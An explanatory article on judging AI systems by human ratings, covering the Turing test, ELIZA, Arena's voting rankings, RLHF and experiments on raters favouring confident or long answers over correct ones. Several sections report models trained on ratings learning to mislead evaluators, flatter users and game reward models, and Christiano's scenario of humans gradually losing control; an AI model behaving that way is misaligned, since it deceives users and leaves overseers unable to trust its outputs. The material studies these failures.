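# Judging AI systems by human impressions, and the risk of selecting for persuasiveness over competence

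## How people's judgements are used to test and train AI systems

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text in response to text. A grader can check some of that text against an answer key, and a computer can run some of it as a program. Developers and buyers rely on human ratings for the rest, and for much of the checkable text too. A human rating is a person's judgement of an AI output, given as a score or a choice between two outputs. Ratings help decide which models top the public rankings, which version of a product a company releases and which product a customer buys. Developers also train models to earn high ratings. Researchers dispute how closely ratings track the quality of the work, and whether training on them produces systems that are better at winning approval than at doing the job.

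Suppose a saver asks two systems whether she is ahead on a fund that fell 50 per cent last year and rose 60 per cent this year. The first answers that she is, because the gain outweighs the loss by ten points, and adds that the fund has recovered well and that patient investors often see this pattern after a downturn. The second answers, "No, you are down 20 per cent." The second is right, since £100 would have fallen to £50 and then risen to £80. But the first answer is warmer, offers a reason and gives the news she hoped for, so she may well prefer it if she doesn't do the sum herself.

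Correctness is whether an output is right by a standard independent of the rater, such as an answer key, a test or a later result. In the fund example, the standard is arithmetic. Approval is how often people accept or prefer a system's outputs, so it depends on the raters as much as on the system. Persuasiveness is how likely an output is to win acceptance, whether or not it is correct. It isn't bad in itself, and the terse reply might have fared better with a line of working. Competence is a system's ability to produce outputs that are correct or that work when someone uses them. One correct reply about a fund is weak evidence of competence, because the second system may have guessed.

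Raters' approval of a system can rise while its correctness stays the same. In an invented example, a system answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Raters accept 50 of the right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones, so approval is 70 per cent and the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right, is 50 per cent. A new version also gets 60 right, but raters accept 52 of those and 30 of the wrong ones. Approval has risen to 82 per cent and the false positive rate to 75 per cent, so a company that tracked only approval would record an improvement even though correctness had not changed.

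### The imitation game and ELIZA

Judging machines by the impression they make is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. The witnesses may boast as much as they like, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations".

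Turing's imitation game is far from a test of competence, as one of his sample exchanges shows. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621. The correct answer is 105,721. Turing notes in the same paper that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. By the same reasoning, a machine pretending to be a man is more convincing if it answers slowly and makes mistakes. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He offered the figure as a forecast, though people sometimes treat it as the pass mark for a "Turing test".

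Sixteen years later, people responded to a very simple program in a way that makes such a test hard to interpret. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) describes a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that searched each typed sentence for a keyword and rearranged the sentence by a rule attached to that word. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program could match "you" and "me", keep whatever stood between them, and print "What makes you think I hate you". It would have handled any other verb the same way. The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. A therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats, so the program needed almost no knowledge of the world. Weizenbaum observed that users credit their conversational partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning that they supply themselves.

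Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that his program ELIZA was not human. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), from the Eliza Archaeology project, follows a more famous story through his later writings. His secretary had watched him build the program and knew what it was, yet after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. Writers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to read understanding into a computer's words. The anecdote is weak evidence of this, because a person can want privacy without believing that the machine is a person. The project could not establish who the secretary was, and its archive research suggests that someone tidied up the well-known published dialogue, in which an unnamed young woman talks to the program. Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from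 what it hears, which is a stricter standard than holding a good conversation. ELIZA could not have met it because it discarded nearly all of its input.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a controlled trial of the game, with 1,023 rounds and two separate groups of participants. In each round, an interrogator held two five-minute text chats at once, one with another participant and one with an AI system, and then said which partner was human. When GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, was prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, under the same prompt, was picked 56 per cent of the time. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 per cent and LLaMa-3.1 to 38. ELIZA scored 23 per cent, and GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model tested without a persona, scored 21. *AI Can Seem More Human Than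 Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the peer-reviewed version, mentions a replication with 15-minute conversations.

Passing the Turing test is evidence of a real ability. A system has to manage tone, timing and small talk for five minutes while a sceptic compares it with a real person, and anyone worried about fraud has reason to care that it can. But the persona prompt doubled the share of interrogators who took GPT-4.5 for a person by changing how it wrote, without adding to its knowledge of law or chemistry. At the low end, a 1960s program built on keyword rules scored about the same as GPT-4o, which can write working software and would rank far higher on competence. Benjamin Bergen, one of the experimenters, told UC San Diego that the test is increasingly a measure of humanlikeness, and that the models won partly by making the mistakes a person would make.

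The result also depends on who is judging. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Rathi, Bergen and Jones gave 50 participants 50 transcripts each from earlier games and asked whether the witness was a human or a machine. When prompted to write informally and make spelling errors, GPT-4o was judged human 84 per cent of the time, more often than real people were. Participants identified ELIZA as a machine 88 per cent of the time, so they were not simply careless, but they relied on cues that a prompt can supply. One was completely certain that a GPT-4o witness was human because it had typed "hbu" and "prob". Participants' accuracy was not significantly linked to their knowledge of language models or to their own estimate of how accurate they were.

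Rapaport (2026) argues in *Has AI Succeeded?* that the Turing test is best understood as a description of how people come to take something for intelligent, and that the judges need not know they are judging. Someone who accepts the AI-written overview at the top of a Google search, for example, in effect treats it as a knowledgeable person's reply. Rapaport contrasts this credulous judge, who merely converses, with an incredulous expert who probes for weaknesses and may reach the opposite verdict on the same system.

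In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Rushing (2024) argues against a conclusion that some scientists draw from the ELIZA effect. They argue that because people attribute minds too readily, good behaviour on a test is no evidence of an ability unless some theoretical feature of the system, such as a link between its words and the world, gives independent reason to expect that ability. Rushing restates this rule in terms of probabilities and derives the absurd consequence that failing the task would be evidence that the system has the theoretical feature. Behaviour must therefore count as some evidence, but how much depends on what the judge could check, and the rules of the imitation game let the judge check very little.

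### Where ratings come from today

Commercial developers collect far more judgements from readers than Turing's interrogators could have supplied, although they do not use the imitation game to rank their products.

| Source | Who judges, and how | Where the ratings go |
|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | Paid workers read two outputs for the same request and choose the better one, usually under written guidelines | Training, and internal evaluation |
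| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons | Users mark the answer to their own question | Product monitoring; training, where the developer chooses |
| A/B tests | A company gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares how they respond | Decisions about which version to release |
| Public votes | Visitors to a website put a question to two anonymous models and vote for an answer | Public rankings; training, where developers reuse the votes |
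| Blind comparison by professionals | A practitioner compares two pieces of work without knowing who or what made them | Reports of how systems perform |

Human judgements collected to report on AI systems can easily end up shaping them. Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. It now applies style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and removes that effect from the ranking. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used votes from the same site to train a model. An A/B test doesn't change a model by itself, but if a company keeps the version its users liked and builds the next one on top of it, those users have helped select what the next model is like. Comparisons by professionals also stop being only a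 report once someone trains a model on them.

Annotators are people a developer hires to judge a model's outputs, generally its answers to questions somebody else wrote. The developer can pick them for their skills, give them reference material and pay them to be careful. In the question-answering part of their study, Wen and colleagues paid $3 for each correct evaluation and $1.50 for each incorrect one. But annotators have no stake in the answer. Users asked the question themselves, so they know what they wanted and sometimes learn later whether the advice worked. Often, though, they asked because they didn't know the answer, and they tend to rate it straight after reading. They also have feelings about the subject. A developer that learns from their reactions risks teaching its model sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.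 An annotator with a calculator and no savings at stake would have had less reason to favour the cheerful answer than the saver with the fund, who was a user.

### From choices to scores

A pile of choices between pairs is not yet a ranking, particularly when different systems have faced different rivals. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It assigns each item a single score, *s*, and sets the chance that one item beats another by the difference between their scores:

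P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

The difference in scores, s_A − s_B, is the log-odds of a win for A, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing. If A leads B by 0.4, A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)) ≈ 1/1.67, or about 60 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent.

In practice, the scores are estimated from the votes. If A has won 60 of 100 comparisons with B, its odds of winning are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and its estimated lead is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. With many items, a computer searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The model can then predict the results of pairings that nobody has tried. If A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 0.4, A should beat C about 69 per cent of the time. This assumes that one scale can order every item, which fails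 if, say, voters like A's jokes only when B is the alternative.

Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. No particular score therefore marks the point at which a system becomes good enough to use. The formula also doesn't include the reason for a win, so if 60 in 100 savers choose the confident wrong answer about the fund, that answer scores 0.4 higher than the correct one.

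### Training a model on ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses such choices to train a model. The developer starts with a model that can already write passable answers, has it produce two or more answers to each of many requests, and asks annotators or users which they prefer.

Next the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict human ratings. It takes a request and an answer and returns a number, which in the common version serves as *s* in the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose annotators chose answer A over answer B, and the reward model currently scores A 0.4 higher than B. The formula then gives their choice a probability of 60 per cent, and training adjusts the reward model to raise that probability. Over many thousands of comparisons, the reward model learns whatever features of the text best predict people's choices. Unlike a table of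 vote totals, it can score an answer that no person has read.

Then the developer trains the original model against those scores. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that higher-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that stops the model from drifting too far from where it began. The cycle repeats many times with no person in the loop, which is the reason for having a reward model at all. (Developers also train on results that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests.)

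Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that this procedure links. The first is correctness, which the developer wants but which takes a lot of work to establish. In one of their tasks, which asks questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), three to five people with no time limit determined the right answers. The second is a human rating, which substitutes for correctness and in that experiment came from one person with three minutes. The third is the reward model's score, which substitutes for the human rating. Each takes less work to obtain than the one before it, but inherits its faults and can add others.

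Their programming task gives a rough measure of these gaps. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its tests, an average of 34 per program. In a pilot study, human evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers had too few ratings to fit a reward model, so they imitated the evaluators by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' ratings, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. Actual correctness predicted the ratings less well, with a correlation of 0.49.

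Gaps of this size might matter little if developers only used the scores to compare finished systems, but they also train systems to raise those scores. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. The result depends on which gap the training exploits. Wen and colleagues cite an early summarising system that its developers trained on ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. The system earned high scores for barely readable summaries, which anyone who looked at them could reject. If the training instead finds answers that raise the reward model's score because they would also win over a human rater, a second check by the same kind of rater will approve them again.

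## Four views of what a human rating is worth

People who build and study AI systems disagree about which tasks call for correct answers and which for answers that people like. If a model has been trained to win raters over, a developer who wants correct answers gains little by asking more raters of the same kind, while one who wants answers that people like may see no problem. Some hold that preference is the right measure of most chatbot work. Others expect training on ratings to make systems more persuasive without making them correct more often. The statisticians behind Arena treat at least part of the bias in ratings as an error they can estimate and remove. Some critics would stop using ratings wherever someone can check the result. One person can hold several of these views. Anastasios Angelopoulos, a co-founder of Arena and its chief executive, has argued for using votes, for correcting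 them, and for measuring business results where a company can.

### Preference as the right measure

Wei-Lin Chiang, another of Arena's founders, explained in *In the Arena*, a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, why his group built a voting site instead of another exam. He gave the example of an email, which has no answer key. Someone who asks for an email to her landlord knows what the landlord is like and what she hopes to get from him, and an examiner doesn't. On this view, no measure of that email's quality is truer than her choice between two drafts.

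Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, sort tests of language models by whether the questions are fixed or constantly renewed, and by whether the score comes from an answer key or from people's preferences. Most tests combine fixed questions with an answer key, because they are cheap and anyone can repeat them. But such questions are rarely open-ended, so they miss much of what people do with chatbots. They also leak into the text that developers train on, so a model may be reciting answers it has already seen. And for many complex tasks, nobody can write an answer key.

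Their site asks visitors to choose between answers rather than score them out of ten, because thousands of strangers don't score by the same standard. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in more than 100 languages. When the researchers sorted the questions by topic, they found 600 clusters, from poetry to medical queries, and the largest held only about 1 per cent of the questions. Angelopoulos told Latent Space that even fifty fixed tests for fifty abilities would not cover the range of things people ask for.

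Angelopoulos makes a stronger claim in Frontier Systems' *Anastasios Angelopoulos of Arena*, a podcast episode with a host who has backed Arena. He says a fixed test loses its meaning once a model has seen the questions, whereas a model can climb Arena's ranking only if new users bring new questions and vote for it. He therefore calls the ranking "impossible to overfit", meaning that no model can do well on it by learning the test instead of the skill. That is too strong, because a developer who can't memorise the answers can still learn what voters like, and voters' tastes change much more slowly than their questions do. Angelopoulos partly concedes this when he adds that the real issue is whether votes are the right metric, and he thinks reasonable people can disagree about that.

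The founders also argue against leaving judgement to experts. ZDNet Korea reports remarks by two of them from Hind's (2025) *Gaming the Arena*, which examines the site as a contest for attention. Ion Stoica recalled that when he asked experts to judge answers, almost all of them said they had no time. Angelopoulos said that the world is turning against the idea of experts as the final judges of everything, and that a person can have a valuable opinion without a doctorate. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), another podcast episode, discusses both the shortcomings of expert-only tests and the limits of what user preferences reveal. Angelopoulos also told Frontier Systems, without giving figures, that many lawyers and scientists already use Arena. If so, open voting includes some expert judgement.

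Chiang and colleagues checked ordinary voters against better-informed ones. They took a random sample of 160 battles between OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. Graduate students at Berkeley judged the same answers blind, checking facts with a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each pair. The original voters agreed with these experts in 73 to 83 per cent of cases. The two experts agreed with each other in 90 per cent of cases for one match-up and 79 per cent for the other. The researchers attributed the experts' disagreements mostly to questions without a right answer, and the voters' remaining disagreements with the experts mainly to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors.

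Those agreement rates make the voters look more reliable than they were, because GPT-4-Turbo was so far ahead. Against Llama-2-13B, a small model from Meta, voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo 81 per cent of the time and one expert preferred it 89 per cent of the time. If every vote named a winner, two people voting independently at those rates would both pick GPT-4-Turbo in about 72 per cent of battles (0.81 × 0.89) and both pick Llama-2-13B in another 2 per cent. They would agree about 74 per cent of the time by chance, and the actual figure was 73. In the other three comparisons between voters and experts, agreement exceeded chance by roughly 5 to 12 percentage points. A single vote is therefore weak evidence of which answer is better. But a ranking rests on thousands of votes, and in both match-ups the voters and the experts put the same model ahead.

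Votes also seem to predict popularity. Google tested an image-editing model on Arena under the code name Nano Banana, and it drew so many users that Google kept the name. Angelopoulos concludes from this and similar cases that a model's reception on the site shows how consumers will receive it. But popularity is another form of approval, so these cases don't show whether voters recognise correct work. Chiang and colleagues are more cautious about whose approval they measure. They expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, warned that the questions might not resemble those in specialised work, and noted that they had assessed helpfulness but not safety.

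### Selection for persuasion

The opposing case appears in Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, from the fourth century BC. The orator Gorgias boasts of visiting the sick with his brother, a doctor, and persuading patients to accept treatment when the doctor could not. He adds that an assembly choosing a public doctor would pick a trained speaker over a trained doctor. Socrates gets him to concede that the speaker has this advantage only among people who know nothing about medicine.

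Socrates then imagines a pastry cook and a doctor competing before children, or before men with no more sense than children, over which of them understands good and bad food. He says the doctor would starve. Later he imagines the cook prosecuting the doctor before a jury of children. The cook reminds them of the treats he has given them, and of the doctor's knives, fasts and bitter drinks. The doctor can truthfully say that he did all this for their health, but the jury would shout him down.

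The cook can win without lying, and the children may be excellent judges of pastry. They go wrong because the question is about health and they can judge only by taste. Gorgias's story about his brother shows that persuasion can also help, since those patients needed the treatment and a good speaker got them to take it. Persuading them did no harm as long as someone who knew medicine had chosen the treatment.

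Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning widens the gap between how well we can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. The gap has always existed, but machine learning can search through a vast number of strategies for whichever scores best. In his example, he could convince Bob to vote for Alice by trying many approaches and keeping whichever works, but he couldn't use this method to help Bob find out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows which attempts succeeded. He draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. He expected a gradual failure, in which the measurements keep looking good while people lose control of where things are heading. The essay supports this forecast with reasoning and offers no experiment.

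Wen and colleagues turned the worry into a testable hypothesis. They call the predicted behaviour "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", because the developer never asks the model to mislead anyone. They argue that people under time pressure take shortcuts, and cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. If raters also fall for rhetoric, the reward model will learn to score it highly, and training will teach the model to use it.

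Christiano's argument and this hypothesis fit together as follows:

1. On some tasks, raters can't establish whether an output is right in the time they have, so they go by signs such as fluency, confidence and a plausible reason.
2. The signs are unreliable. Some wrong outputs have them and some right outputs lack them.
3. Developers train or select systems to earn higher ratings, or higher scores from a reward model that predicts ratings.
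4. On at least some of these tasks, adding the signs is easier than getting the output right, and training finds the easier way.
5. The people who check the finished system go by the same signs.

If all five premises hold, approval will rise faster than correctness on those tasks, and raters will accept a growing share of the wrong outputs.

Few people would dispute the first two premises, and the factual errors that Arena's voters missed illustrate both. The argument depends most on the fourth. Being right is one way to look right, and it may be the easiest way when raters catch most mistakes. Another obstacle, which Wen and colleagues point to, is that a model trains only against the reward model, so it can fool people only with tricks that work on both. The barely readable summaries that earned a high ROUGE score, for example, would not have impressed a reader. The fifth premise fails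 if the developer checks the model more carefully at the end than it could during training. The argument also applies only where an answer can look right without being right. It doesn't apply to the tone of an email to a landlord, for example, because the tone is right if the sender reads it and likes it.

### Bias as an error to estimate and correct

A biased instrument is usually still useful if its bias is known. If a thermometer always reads two degrees high, we can subtract two degrees. Human ratings could be corrected in the same way if we can find out how raters go wrong and how often.

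Some errors in human ratings are random. Voters in the Berkeley comparison gave GPT-4-Turbo a smaller lead than either expert did in both match-ups, as would be expected if some voters weren't paying attention. Random votes pull the result towards 50 per cent but don't change which model is ahead, so the order still emerges with enough votes. Angelopoulos told Frontier Systems that individual users rarely agree, but that he was surprised by how much of their behaviour becomes predictable at scale. Some careless voters can also be found and removed. Chiang and colleagues tested a statistical filter on 25 users who had typed things like "hi" a hundred times and 25 normal users. At its stricter setting, the filter flagged 14 users, 13 of them correctly, and missed the other 12 careless ones.

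A taste that most raters share is a harder problem, because more votes only measure it more precisely. It can be estimated if someone establishes the right answers for a sample of outputs. Let *t* be the share of right answers that raters accept, and *f* the false positive rate. Approval is then a mixture of the two:

approval = correctness × *t* + (1 − correctness) × *f*

Rearranging gives an estimate of correctness from approval alone:

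correctness = (approval − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

For the first version of the invented system that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, *t* is 50/60, or 0.83, *f* is 0.50 and approval is 0.70. The formula gives (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.83 − 0.50), or about 0.60, which is the true share of correct answers. The developer could learn *t* and *f* from a sample, then estimate correctness from ratings without checking every answer.

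The correction goes wrong if training changes the rates and the developer keeps using the old ones. For the new version of that system, correctness was still 0.60, but *f* had risen to 0.75 and approval to 0.82. A developer using the old values of *t* and *f* would calculate (0.82 − 0.50) / (0.83 − 0.50) and conclude that the system was right about 96 per cent of the time. With newly measured values, the formula gives 0.60 again. Correction can therefore still work after the kind of training that Christiano worried about, but only if the developer pays people to establish the right answers for each new version, and only on tasks where they can.

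Arena's own correction, style control, needs no right answers because it adjusts only for features that a computer can count. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang present it as a first step towards separating what an answer says from how it says it. They warn that their analysis is observational, meaning that they used existing votes and did not vary the style of answers in an experiment. A longer answer may also be a better one, for instance when it sets out its reasoning on a hard problem, and correcting for length would then take away credit it had earned. Unjustified confidence is even harder to correct for, because a computer can't tell whether confidence is justified without knowing the right answer.

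Researchers also have to decide which preferences to treat as errors. Angelopoulos told Latent Space that people are clearly biased but that it isn't clear whether this is good or bad, and that his team tries to describe the biases without judging them. Style control was optional on the site at the time, and he worried that making it the default would impose the team's opinion on everyone. One of the interviewers replied that having no opinion is also an opinion. If users find lists easier to read, removing the effect of lists makes a ranking a less accurate record of what they want, even if it makes the ranking a better guide to substance.

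*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) names three of Arena's advantages as a measuring instrument: voters don't know which model they are judging, a large and changing public judges the same models for months, and many of those models are fixed versions. If the verdicts on a fixed model change, the model can't be the cause, so researchers can use the change to study the judges. Surge AI, which has a commercial interest because it sells human-labelled data, thinks that no correction can make up for poor votes. It objects that voters are unpaid, have no reason to take care, and can keep voting however often they miss invented facts. This objection goes too far if it is about noise, which averaging can handle. It has more force against errors that most voters share and that no one has measured.

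### Checked results wherever there are any

Those who want results to replace ratings begin with cases like computer programs. If a program can be run, there is little reason to ask people whether it looks as if it would work, and a persuasive explanation won't help it pass its tests. They don't need to know how biased raters are, because they no longer use ratings, and they can use the results to train a system as well as test it.

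On this view, the fear that models have memorised a test is a reason to use new questions, but it doesn't by itself favour votes, because new questions can still have answer keys. The classification by Chiang and colleagues includes such tests, for example those built on annual exams or weekly programming contests. Votes are favoured only when a request has no right answer, and many requests do have one.

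Nathan Lambert came close to this position in 2024 in *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, published in his newsletter Interconnects. He called ChatBotArena crucial for a first ranking of models but said it could not show which of them solve the hardest problems. After reading the published battles, he thought the ranking reflected writing style and willingness to comply with requests. He wanted specific benchmarks and judges with expertise in the field for difficult work, though he admitted that this is neither cheap nor convenient. He also objected to averaging over every kind of question, because a problem that only one model can solve barely affects an average that includes thousands they can all solve.

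A small test by Chiang and colleagues illustrates his point about averages. They compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, a weaker model from Meta, on 30 questions from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97 per cent of the time on programming games in Python and 53 per cent on recommending films. Another version of GPT-4 judged the answers, so the figures may be biased towards GPT-4. Still, such a large gap between topics suggests that a buyer who needs software would learn more from the programming questions alone, and a computer could also check those answers by running the code.

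Angelopoulos himself prefers results when a business can measure them. When Frontier Systems asked him how a chip company should judge the output of AI models, he said to look for the business outcome its customers want. If a model is meant to help Amazon sell more, he said, the feedback should be in dollars. But dollars can mislead in the same way as votes. A shopping assistant that talks people into buying the wrong vacuum cleaner raises sales, at least until customers return their purchases. The shop can treat that revenue as a checked result, but for the customer it measures how persuasive the assistant was. Anyone who proposes to judge models by results still has to specify whose results count and how long to wait for them.

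Checks also have gaps. The two-test reward that Wen and colleagues used for programming left out most of what the full set of tests covered. Real use can turn up failures that nobody thought to test for. Angelopoulos says that models from famous laboratories still sometimes return an empty page when asked to build a website. A computer can easily detect an empty page, but only after someone has learned that this check is needed.

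Results can also depend on human judgement. The answer key for the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used came from people too, though they weren't rushed. For tasks like that, replacing ratings with checked results means replacing hurried judgement with careful judgement, and the main obstacle is cost. Other results, such as how pension advice turns out, arrive too late to guide training. The email to the landlord may get the boiler repaired, but we still wouldn't know whether the other draft would have done better.

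The case for judging AI systems by results becomes stronger as they take on longer jobs. Angelopoulos expects work to shift towards agents, which carry out long chains of actions with little supervision. A person who gives an agent a thumbs-up at the end may not know which of its steps deserved it. He says the right way to evaluate such work is still unknown and nobody has built it.

### The facts in dispute

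Part of this disagreement is about values, which experiments can't settle. Two people can agree on every fact about how voters respond to lists and still disagree over whether a ranking should count that response. Much of the rest depends on four questions that researchers can investigate.

One open question is whether raters prefer a polished wrong answer or a plain right one. The Berkeley comparison doesn't settle this, because experts and voters both ranked GPT-4-Turbo as the better model, so the ranking involved no conflict between polish and substance. If raters usually spot the error, their preferences are a decent guide even to factual work. If they usually miss it, votes are defensible only for requests such as the email, where the user's own purpose is the standard.

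Another question is how training affects raters' bias. If raters slightly favour confident answers, training might leave the effect small, or it might push a system towards confidence until the effect is large. The persuasion argument holds only if the effect grows, and grows faster than correctness improves. Those who would correct for the bias can tolerate some growth, but they need to measure the error rates again before the old measurements become useless.

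Ratings might be wrong about many individual answers and still predict which systems do the best work, just as a vote can produce a sound ranking even when many voters are mistaken. Testing this requires following rated work into use and recording whether the software ran or the advice helped. A close match would make ratings an easy way to forecast results that take months to arrive, while a poor match would strengthen the case for waiting for those results before judging a system.

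Finally, the judges might improve. The persuasion argument depends on how much raters can check in the time they have, and they might be able to check more with extra time, better tools, or a second AI system arguing against the first. If such help lets an ordinary person catch an expert's mistakes, people can go on judging work they could not have produced themselves. Otherwise ratings will lose value as the work gets harder, and a second AI system might only give the judges another persuasive argument to assess.

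## Whether raters prefer answers that look good to answers that are right

To learn whether raters prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain right one, a researcher has to know which answers are wrong and vary polish independently of correctness. Ordinary votes seldom allow this, so several groups have run experiments that set the two against each other. Most did so in 2023, with models that developers have since replaced. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, or mistakes that are harder to spot, so the exact figures may not carry over. There is less reason to think that human raters have changed.

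### Planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023) ran the most direct test in *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in several ways and corrected the results by hand. Some answers were right, some contained factual errors, and some were factually right but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. The researchers left out mathematics, programming and other subjects that required expertise. When asked how to deal with stress, an answer with "major" errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

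The judges were 377 workers in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They saw two answers side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. Wu and Aji also gave 200 of the 5,280 comparisons to 20 people they call experts, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Elo uses the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model, on a scale where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

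| Kind of answer | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Correct facts in poor grammar, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| About three major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| About three major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

The crowd rated the long answers with major errors 55 points above the short correct ones, which is an expected score of about 58 per cent, counting a tie as half a win. The experts rated the short correct answers 137 points higher, an expected score of about 69 per cent. The crowd also rated answers with major errors about the same as answers with poor grammar, while the experts much preferred the ones with poor grammar.

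Doubling the length of a correct answer raised its rating by 121 points among the crowd and 133 among the experts. Removing three major errors from a long answer raised its rating by only 66 points among the crowd, but by 270 among the experts. By this measure, both groups liked length about equally, but the experts penalized errors more. Preferring longer answers isn't necessarily a mistake, since 100 words of sound advice on stress contain more advice than 50. The expert ratings are rough, because some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

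The crowd tended to favour accurate answers when style was equal. Among long answers in fluent English, its ratings fell from 1091 with no errors to 1074 with one minor error, 1032 with several minor errors and 1025 with several major errors. But the 66-point gap between the first and last of these gives the correct answer an expected score of only 59 per cent, and a modest difference in length was enough to outweigh it.

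### Confident wording and long explanations

Confidence is a subtler cue than length, and more tempting to rely on, because people who know a subject often speak about it confidently. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five models a hidden instruction to write either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered "how to" questions. Workers recruited through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies, then marked each response for factual errors. The researchers checked a subset of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates.

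They found factual errors in 24.6 per cent of the assertive responses, 20.3 per cent of those written without a special instruction and 12.5 per cent of the cautious ones. The crowd marked errors in 2.2, 4.3 and 7.1 per cent respectively, which is the opposite order. Even if all its marks were correct, the crowd caught only about one in eleven of the assertive responses that contained errors, compared with more than half of the cautious ones that did.

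These figures exclude refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common. The remaining cautious responses were also shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The subset of 300 covered five kinds of instruction, so each of the researchers' percentages is based on about 60 responses or fewer, and chance could explain part of the difference between 24.6 and 12.5 per cent. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap between the crowd's 2.2 per cent and the researchers' 24.6 per cent.

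Other workers, who scored overall quality from 1 to 5, also preferred assertive responses. Assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, although Hosking and colleagues point out that good responses may simply seem more assertive. In an earlier part of the study, refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

Steyvers and colleagues studied a related question in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Participants read a model's answers and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

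The researchers then matched the wording of each explanation to the model's internal confidence, so that an explanation sounded unsure when that confidence was low. Participants' estimates moved closer to the true accuracy for all three models tested, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their judgments were still less accurate than the model's internal confidence. Raters can therefore reasonably take confident wording as a sign of a right answer, provided the model sounds confident only when it has reason to. Hosking's assertive models didn't meet this condition, because they had been told to sound sure of everything.

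Style can also mislead people who are comparing whole systems. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained smaller, open models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the imitators' outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On tests with answer keys, however, the imitators closed little or none of the gap between the original small models and ChatGPT, except on tasks well covered by the training examples. The imitators had learned ChatGPT's fluent, orderly style much more easily than its knowledge.

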